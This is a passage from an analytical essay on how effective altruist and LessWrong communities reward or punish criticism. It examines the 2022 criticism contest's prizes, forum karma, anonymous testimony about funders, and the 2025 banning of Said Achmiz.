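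In 2023, GiveWell settled on a 10% reduction in its estimate of deworming's benefit. Cohen explains in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* that GiveWell gave equal weight to two models. The total benefit, in units of log income, was 0.115 if the gain stays constant and 0.093 if it shrinks. The average is 0.104, about 10% below the original figure. McGuire accepted in a note on the original post that GiveWell's higher starting point was reasonable.

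The money involved was probably closer to $2 million than $8 million, since 10% is the bottom of Cohen's range. Moving it would also have gained less than the full amount, because the money would have done some good if spent on deworming. If each dollar did 10% less good there than elsewhere, moving $2 million would have been worth about as much as an extra $200,000, which is still more than the whole prize fund. But this is an estimate about past grants, and GiveWell could not yet say how the new figure would affect later ones.

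The contest deserves at most part of the credit. McGuire and his colleagues were already replicating GiveWell's analysis for their own research on happiness and might have published their deworming critique anyway. GiveWell valued the work more highly than the contest's judges did. It gave the Happier Lives Institute $20,000 for helping inspire GiveWell's own contest, in which Bates's review of GiveWell's model won $5,000. The larger contest had paid $25,000 for Bates's two entries and $1,000 for the deworming critique. The prizes aren't exactly comparable, since GiveWell had an extra reason to thank the deworming critics, but the reversal suggests that a critic's reward depends heavily on who is judging and what they need to know.

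### Four winners out of 31

A commenter on the EA Forum later went through the summaries of the 31 winning entries and counted only four as "criticism of effective altruism". The commenter meant criticism that a sceptical outsider would make, or that might lead a member to think less of the movement or consider leaving. The four were Nielsen's notes, Tyler Alterman's account of how devoting his life to doing the most good had gone wrong for him, Abraham Rowe's list of critiques he wanted to read, and an essay on disillusionment by an author called Helen. Together they won $12,000, a tenth of the prize money.

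Gloor's essay isn't on the list, perhaps because he presented it as a new framework rather than an attack. But many effective altruists want to protect future generations partly because they think it is good for more happy people to exist. If Gloor is right, nobody is obliged to care whether more happy people exist. Counting his essay raises the total to $32,000.

Five more entries, each of which won $1,000, could reasonably be grouped with it. Mowshowitz attacked the assumptions behind the contest. Richard Pettigrew challenged the usual rule for weighing uncertain outcomes, and David Thorstad asked what people must believe about the future for reducing existential risk to be so valuable. Spencer Greenberg argued that many members' aims are hard to reconcile with their doubts about objective morality. Nicolas Côté and Bastian Steuwer objected to judging charity by the value of one additional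 unit of resources.

| What counts | Winning entries | Prize money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's four | 4 | $12,000 | 10% |
| The four and Gloor | 5 | $32,000 | 27% |
| The four, Gloor and five other challenges to basic assumptions | 10 | $37,000 | 31% |
| Criticism of a particular organisation's work, or of Cotra's report | 10 | $64,000 | 53% |

The commenter's own definition is also broad enough to include more than the four they counted. Sempere's review isn't among them, but learning from it that the movement's largest funder may have spent $200 million badly could easily make a member think less of the movement.

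On any of these counts, the judges awarded more money to specific criticism than to challenges to foundations. This fits poorly with Alexander's view that effective altruists reward sweeping attacks too readily. But his evidence was about what people enjoy and applaud, and these judges were following rules that favoured focused work. They may well have applauded sweeping criticism while giving more of the prize money to specific criticism.

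None of this shows that the judges were biased against foundational work, because that depends on how much of it they received. About 296 submissions remained after the disqualifications. If 40 of them were criticism of effective altruism in the commenter's sense, then 4 of those 40 won, or 10%, compared with 27 of the other 256, or almost 11%. The judges would have treated both kinds about equally. If there were 120 such submissions, the rates would be about 3% and 15%, and the judges would need to explain the difference.

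Someone could do this count, since many of the entries are still on the EA Forum. Raters would have to classify the entries without knowing which had won, and rate their quality separately, because weak essays deserve to lose whatever their subject. The count would still miss people like Kronopath who never entered. If the wording of the rules kept foundational critics away, even a fair panel would have had few of their essays to choose from.

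### What the judges thought was missing

Leech was pleased with the contest and found dozens of new points in the entries he read. But he wrote that most people made the same points, some of which critics had been making since 2011. He saw three possible explanations: the movement doesn't respond to critics, critics don't read one another, or there are only a few basic objections to make. He thought academics were "stuck in 2015" and attacked the movement as it was before it turned towards the long-term future. He said some had only answered a book the philosopher Peter Singer published in 2009.

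He removed his examples because he thought they were unkind, so readers can't check how fair he was. An objection may also be old because nobody has dealt with it. One such objection is that effective altruists underestimate how uncertain their choice of causes is. Leech called it probably the fairest he hears from outsiders. A judge who gives credit for novelty will tend to pass over such objections.

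Another judge, who described their own views as left-leaning and non-consequentialist, had doubted that the contest would attract good foundational work and was pleasantly surprised. This judge would still have liked to see well-informed criticism from socialists and anarchists. The movement's loudest online critics hadn't entered, which was unsurprising, since people who want effective altruism to disappear have little reason to improve it. The judge liked Nielsen's suggestion of a second panel of people strongly opposed to the movement. If that panel scored the same entries, the differences between the two sets of scores would show how much the choice of insiders as judges had affected the results.

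One panellist speculated that the more an entry challenged the movement's foundations, the less likely it was to contain clear, practical recommendations, perhaps because each takes so much work that few authors manage both. Nobody published a count to check this. If the panellist was right, judges who give credit for being constructive will mark down foundational work even when they have nothing against it. This would support Mowshowitz's complaint better than his own reading of the announcement does, because it doesn't depend on anyone hearing a hidden message.

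The judges' comments suggest that the penalty existed but didn't stop entries from winning prizes. They gave Nielsen $5,000 and Lin $20,000, even though they thought his notes were weaker for offering no alternative to effective altruism and wished she had done more for people who have to make decisions now. The organisers also let no one veto an entry, partly so that controversial entries could win with strong support from a few judges.

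### A prize for attacking the prize

Mowshowitz won $1,000. The judges liked his list of 21 assumptions, but many of them disagreed with items on it and with his claims about criticism. They faulted his entry for being long, a bit convoluted and short of recommendations that people in the movement would find actionable. That was close to the standard he had objected to. The judges also had an unavoidable conflict of interest, since he was criticising all of them. When they announced the winners, they pointed readers to Alexander's essay for another view.

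Looking back, Mowshowitz called his post "largely a failed experiment". He thought that winning a lesser prize had in a sense proved its point, but that he hadn't changed people's minds and the post had no lasting value. The prize doesn't prove much. He took it as proof that the judges would only pretend to listen to fundamental criticism, but he could also have taken a rejection as proof that they wouldn't listen at all. A top prize might have counted against his view, but most entrants with ordinary essays didn't win one either.

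A reader on LessWrong disagreed with his verdict and thought the post had aged "incredibly well". The reader wrote that the top prizes had gone to long, tidy essays with small suggestions on familiar subjects, while the contest did nothing to prevent the FTX disaster and an entry about conflicts of interest won nothing. That description of the winners fits Bates's work better than Gloor's, which the judges called an ambitious rethinking of its field. The complaint about FTX is harder to answer, because the organisers had asked people to criticise ideas instead of speculating about anyone's motives or character. This is usually good advice, but it also discouraged people from asking in public whether they could trust the man whose fund was paying for the prizes.

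## How critics fared: votes, testimony and a ban

A small panel judged the contest under written rules, but anyone with an EA Forum account can vote on posts there. Alexander cited those votes as evidence that effective altruists enjoy being attacked. He wrote in *Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* that a careful post by a community leader typically earned 25 karma, or maybe 50. A post against development aid based on randomised trials had earned 389, the sixth-highest score in the forum's history, and he said that only stronger criticisms had outranked it. He also counted 147 posts tagged as criticism of effective altruism, a number that had grown to 490 by 2025.

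### What karma measures

All ten of the highest-scoring posts of 2022 were about the community itself, although community posts received less than a third of that year's karma. The forum's staff attributed this to the way scores add up. Most people who vote on a post upvote it, so its score depends heavily on how many readers feel able to judge it. More people have an opinion about the forum's font than can judge a technical problem with randomised trials. High-scoring posts also stay on the front page longer, where they collect more votes. A critical post might therefore outscore a careful ordinary one because more people had a view on it, rather than because they liked being criticised. The forum was also growing, so later posts had more potential voters.

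Alexander also took his example from the top of the list, and scores further down vary widely. Among the posts on the forum's page for *Criticism of effective altruism culture*, a 2022 complaint about free spending has 562 points and a 2025 essay on the movement's structural flaws has 10. Specific complaints can also score highly. On the page for *Criticism of effective altruist organizations*, an argument that the charity StrongMinds should not yet be top-rated has 337 points, and an argument that Open Philanthropy should move most of its near-term funding to animal welfare has 524.

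Those scores don't refute Alexander, because most of the voters aren't the people being criticized. A complaint about Open Philanthropy's spending could score well even if the few people who chose the grants hated it.

The tag counts are even weaker evidence, because not every tagged post is a criticism. Posts tagged *Criticism of effective altruist causes* include an advance notice of the criticism contest and a reply to critics of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. A count also means little without the total number of posts. A fairer test would take all the posts from one year, pair critical posts with others of similar length and subject, and compare their typical scores.

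### A warning about Bankman-Fried's money

One entrant in the 2022 contest, writing under a pseudonym, argued that effective altruists had a conflict of interest over Sam Bankman-Fried, because people who depend on a very rich donor have a reason to adopt political and moral views that suit the donor. The entrant cited 80,000 Hours, which had covered Bankman-Fried favourably while he was funding the movement, and advised readers to be sceptical of what it published about him, FTX and cryptocurrency.

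One panellist later put the losing entry on a personal list of entries worth attention, after some hesitation. The panellist disagreed with parts of it but thought that relying on a few funders was an important risk, and had not seen anyone raise it on the forum before.

After FTX collapsed, the entry looked like a missed warning. The author had found a real weakness, since people who lived on Bankman-Fried's money had little reason to investigate him. But the author did not accuse him of fraud or predict that his company would fail. A commenter under the entry came closer, asking whether his fortune included fees from scams and Ponzi schemes in the cryptocurrency markets, and why effective altruists weren't more curious about it. But those questions were mainly about other people's crimes. A prize might have made readers more wary of Bankman-Fried, but it probably would not have uncovered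 what he was doing with his customers' money.

### Shallow and deep critiques

In January 2023, about ten effective altruists anonymously published *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words. They used the losing entry to illustrate their claim that the movement is very open to "shallow" critiques and closed to "deep" ones. They described a shallow critic as someone who proposes a technical adjustment in insiders' language, such as rating a programme 12% higher. A deep critic, in their account, says that something fundamental is wrong, attacks prominent people or their ideas, or sounds like an outsider, often a political one. They added that a commenter had given well-supported reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried but deleted the comment because readers downvoted it so heavily.

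This sounds like the accusation Alexander had mocked six months earlier, but the two sides partly agree. Sempere's review of the criminal justice grants was specific in Alexander's sense. By the anonymous group's standards, the review was shallow in using the language of cost-effectiveness but deep in attacking a powerful funder. Alexander and the group would both expect such a review to cause trouble. The warning about Bankman-Fried also named a powerful person, so its failure to win a prize fits Alexander's view about as well as the group's.

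Alexander and the group disagree about small corrections. The group expected effective altruists to welcome them, and GiveWell did welcome the deworming critique, though its staff had as much reason to be offended as the psychiatrists in Alexander's essay. The group's prediction therefore fits this case better.

A commenter under *Doing EA Better* used Alexander's essay to support the critics. In the commenter's experience, members would happily discuss whether someone's discounting formula was wrong, but not practical complaints or complaints about individuals. The commenter took Alexander to be making the same point. The commenter also thought that powerful members only pretended to welcome criticism, but admitted that this might be completely wrong, since outsiders can't see how those members make decisions. Another reply pointed out that the movement's orthodoxy had changed several times,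 for instance when leaders stopped urging people to take highly paid jobs and donate their salaries. These changes show that leaders can change their minds, but don't establish that criticism was the reason.

The anonymous group asked readers to focus on its high-level claims rather than have "hyper-specific debates" about its examples. This request is awkward because the examples are the group's evidence. But the group was specific about the forum's voting system. Established users can have 10 or even 16 times the voting power of others, and the forum hides comments whose scores fall too low. If two senior users cast downvotes worth 9 points each, a comment that 13 other people liked could have a score of −5 from 15 votes. A newcomer would assume that 5 people liked it and 10 didn't. The group wanted everyone's vote to count equally and the forum to stop hiding unpopular comments.

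Alexander looked at the most popular posts, while the group looked at comments buried by downvotes. Both observations can be true, because readers could easily upvote a polished critique on the front page and still downvote a blunt one in a comment thread.

### Testimony about funding and careers

The group stayed anonymous because its members feared for their jobs and grants. Most worked on existential risk, where much of the money came from Open Philanthropy and, until its collapse, FTX. They accepted that funders sincerely valued disagreement. But they saw few grants going to unorthodox work, and had heard grantmakers dismiss research because its authors didn't share the movement's outlook. They concluded that for most people "the only robust strategy is to keep your mouth shut".

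The group's main named example was *Democratising Risk*, a paper in which Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised some of the movement's approaches to existential risk. The group wrote that the two lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. The group also wrote that several senior figures tried to stop its publication, mostly for fear of offending funders, and that the dispute divided Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for much of 2021.

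The group did not name the senior figures, so readers can't ask them for their side. When another critic retold the story in 2025, a commenter objected that he had left out a simple explanation, that the paper might not have been very good. Reviewers are right to advise against publishing weak work, and funders to take it into account, but that doesn't justify telling authors to hold back a paper because it might upset a donor. Someone would need to see what the senior figures wrote to Cremer and Kemp to tell whether they were objecting to the paper's quality or worrying about donors.

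Anonymous testimony has a similar problem. Most grant applicants fail, and a rejected critic usually can't tell whether the funder disliked the criticism or the project. Ten people who already agree with one another are also not a representative sample of the movement. But people who are afraid to speak won't sign their names, so a reader who ignores all anonymous reports would miss any real punishment of critics. The fear does damage even if it is mistaken, because critics who expect punishment keep quiet.

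Friendship, like money, can discourage criticism. A commenter on *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* quoted a passage suggesting that organisations working on the long-term future receive little public evaluation partly because the possible evaluators are their staff's social peers. The commenter thought the neglect of criticism was a bigger problem. For example, a qualified machine-learning researcher had published several critical posts about deceptive AI, and one of them had drawn at most two comments on its substance.

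### The case against welcoming every critic

Lizka Vaintrob, who ran the 2022 contest, strongly favoured criticism when she joined the Centre for Effective Altruism and once thought it virtuous to engage with all of it, but she later became more aware of its downsides. She still believed that fear makes criticism scarce, and that strict rules about its form would stifle some of the best. But she had seen how hard it is to get anything done, how little thanks people receive for trying, and how public criticism deters them from taking visible jobs. She wrote that some critics dislike a project for reasons they don't state, or only want to vent.

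Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, took this further in *Criticism is sanctified in EA* (2024), complaining that "gadflies are protected and doers are punished". She wanted people to judge criticism as they would judge a charity, by how much good it does for the time it takes. She argued that answering a critic feels urgent and looks virtuous, while nobody sees the grant application or partnership that the person gave up to do it. *Focusing on bad criticism is dangerous to your epistemics* describes a subtler risk, that people who spend too long on bad objections may start to see their own position as the virtuous one.

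Elmore's post earned 306 karma. It was a broad complaint about the movement's culture and named no culprits, so its success slightly supports Alexander's original observation.

Her critics had good answers. One noted that people criticise projects on the forum but mostly carry them out elsewhere, so anyone who judges the movement by its forum will overestimate how much of its activity is criticism. Another said that journals and newspapers have peer reviewers and fact-checkers, while a false claim on the forum may go uncorrected unless a reader objects. A third said that the most prestigious effective altruists had all earned their standing by doing things.

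A philosopher who had defended the movement in a paper agreed with Elmore that some members accept criticism whether or not it makes sense. Readers had accused him of bad faith when he shared a draft criticising the movement's critics. He thought the habit had faded since early 2023, but changed his mind when a commenter called it unfair to say that Leif Wenar's attack on effective altruism in *Wired* discouraged life-saving aid. The comment had two votes of agreement, so it is weak evidence of a wider problem. The way readers responded to his draft is better evidence, though he gave only his own account of it.

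The most useful reply came from a commenter who had applied to the FTX Future Fund and answered questions about far-fetched ways the project might do harm, while FTX was committing an enormous fraud. The commenter wrote that "criticism of the locally powerful is undersupplied", while ordinary people trying to do a good job get far too much. If so, Elmore and the anonymous group could both be right about the cases they knew.

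### The banning of Said Achmiz

Another person replied to Elmore, denying that rationalists treat all criticism as sacred. They cited the hundreds of hours that LessWrong's members and administrators had spent arguing over whether Said Achmiz's criticism did more good than harm. Achmiz had commented on the site for many years, often asking authors for a definition or an example. On 22 August 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, banned him for three years.

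Habryka wrote in *Banning Said Achmiz* (2025) that he had spent about a hundred hours in almost every one of the previous seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented. He described two patterns that online communities fall into. In the "LinkedIn attractor", members protect one another's reputations and say nothing bad in public. In the "sneer attractor", they tear things down with complaints so vague that each reader can supply a different reason for agreeing. Habryka accepted that Achmiz helped keep LessWrong from becoming like LinkedIn, and he was glad that the site was not like the EA Forum either, but he thought Achmiz was pushing it towards sneering.

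Habryka described a typical exchange with Achmiz. Achmiz asks a question that could be either curious or accusing. The author writes a long answer, Achmiz dismisses it as inadequate, and the author tries again. If someone asks what the accusation is, Achmiz says he is only discussing the subject. Habryka guessed that a critical comment takes about a fifth as long to write as a good answer to it. The critic can leave at any time, but the author feels obliged to continue. A few replies into a thread, almost all the voters are moderators or a handful of very active users, so an author may mistake their votes for the opinion of the whole site.

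Habryka justified a severe penalty with an argument from the economics of crime. If an offender gains *g* and the chance of being caught is *p*, the penalty must exceed *g*/*p* to deter the offence. An offence worth 10 that moderators catch half the time needs a penalty above 20. Veiled aggression is hard to prove, so *p* is low and the penalty should be high. A commenter objected that moderators will also punish innocent people, especially when the offence is hard to identify, and that harsher penalties make those mistakes worse. Habryka agreed that his formula had left this out.

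Zack M. Davis, a frequent LessWrong author and a friend of Achmiz's, replied the following May in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (Davis, 2026). He argued that a site can't force people to get their arguments right unless commenters point out what is wrong, and that Habryka had hardly considered whether Achmiz's objections were correct. In one of Habryka's examples, an author claimed that his explanation of yeast would let readers make cider. Achmiz cited cider-making instructions warning that simple methods give poor results. Habryka presented this as an insinuation about the author, but it was also a relevant fact about cider.

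Davis also checked Habryka's June 2025 claim that Achmiz discouraged more than half of the regular authors whose posts he often commented on. Habryka had named Alexander as one of them. When Davis asked, Alexander said that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Habryka replied that Achmiz's name had come up when he and Alexander talked about the site around 2019. Asked again in 2026, Alexander said, "I don't remember and basically trust Oli." Jacob Falkovich, another author on Habryka's list, had written in 2018 that his view of Achmiz's disagreeableness changed from negative to positive once he learned it was deliberate.

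Davis did find real complaints. Duncan Sabien had withheld a post because of Achmiz, and Elizabeth van Nostrand thought it would be good if he left. Two other authors disliked his comments but preferred a narrower remedy. LessWrong already let established authors ban a commenter from their own posts, and eight had banned Achmiz. Davis thought that was enough, but Habryka disagreed because authors feel social pressure to respond. He said he would have imposed the ban even if no prominent author had complained. Davis has a strong reply, which is that whether authors complained is relevant because they should have been complaining if Achmiz's comments were bad enough to threaten the site.

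Several people answered Davis in the comments. One distinguished two kinds of comment that authors might call nitpicking. Pointing out that a mathematician's sum should start at 1 instead of 0 is helpful, even though the proof is easily repaired, but answering "I need to fill my car with gas" with the objection that only the tank needs filling wastes everyone's time. Davis replied that people who dislike being corrected have a motive to describe helpful comments as useless, and that readers can downvote a silly question. Another opponent denied that Achmiz was usually right, calling many of his comments illogical and saying that he had once misdescribed a source.

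Alexander's distinction doesn't settle Achmiz's case. Achmiz picked out particular sentences by particular authors, and Alexander would expect those authors to be hurt. But Achmiz often didn't say what was wrong with the sentences, whereas the psychiatrists in Alexander's example knew what they were accused of. The comment that began the argument about yeast, for instance, consisted of two quotations from the author's post and the word "Hm."

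The effects of the ban are unclear. Before the ban, one reader estimated that losing Achmiz would make the site about 5% less valuable. After Davis's post, the same reader wrote that the site had become less valuable, but was not sure how much the ban had contributed. A former lurker said that fear of Achmiz was about an eighth of the reason they had drifted away. LessWrong's records would give better evidence if someone compared how many new authors return after their first post, and how many substantive objections each post receives, before and after August 2025. Other changes to the site could still explain a difference.

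The site lost at least one other critic over the ban, a user who announced that they were deactivating their account in protest. Several supporters of the ban asked this user to stay because they valued the user's criticism, which they found free of sneering. Their replies suggest that they objected to Achmiz's manner more than to criticism itself, but another commenter doubted that a forum could remove that manner without also reducing criticism. This commenter argued that criticism is thankless work and that discouraging the quick, easy kind would reduce the amount of criticism without improving its quality.
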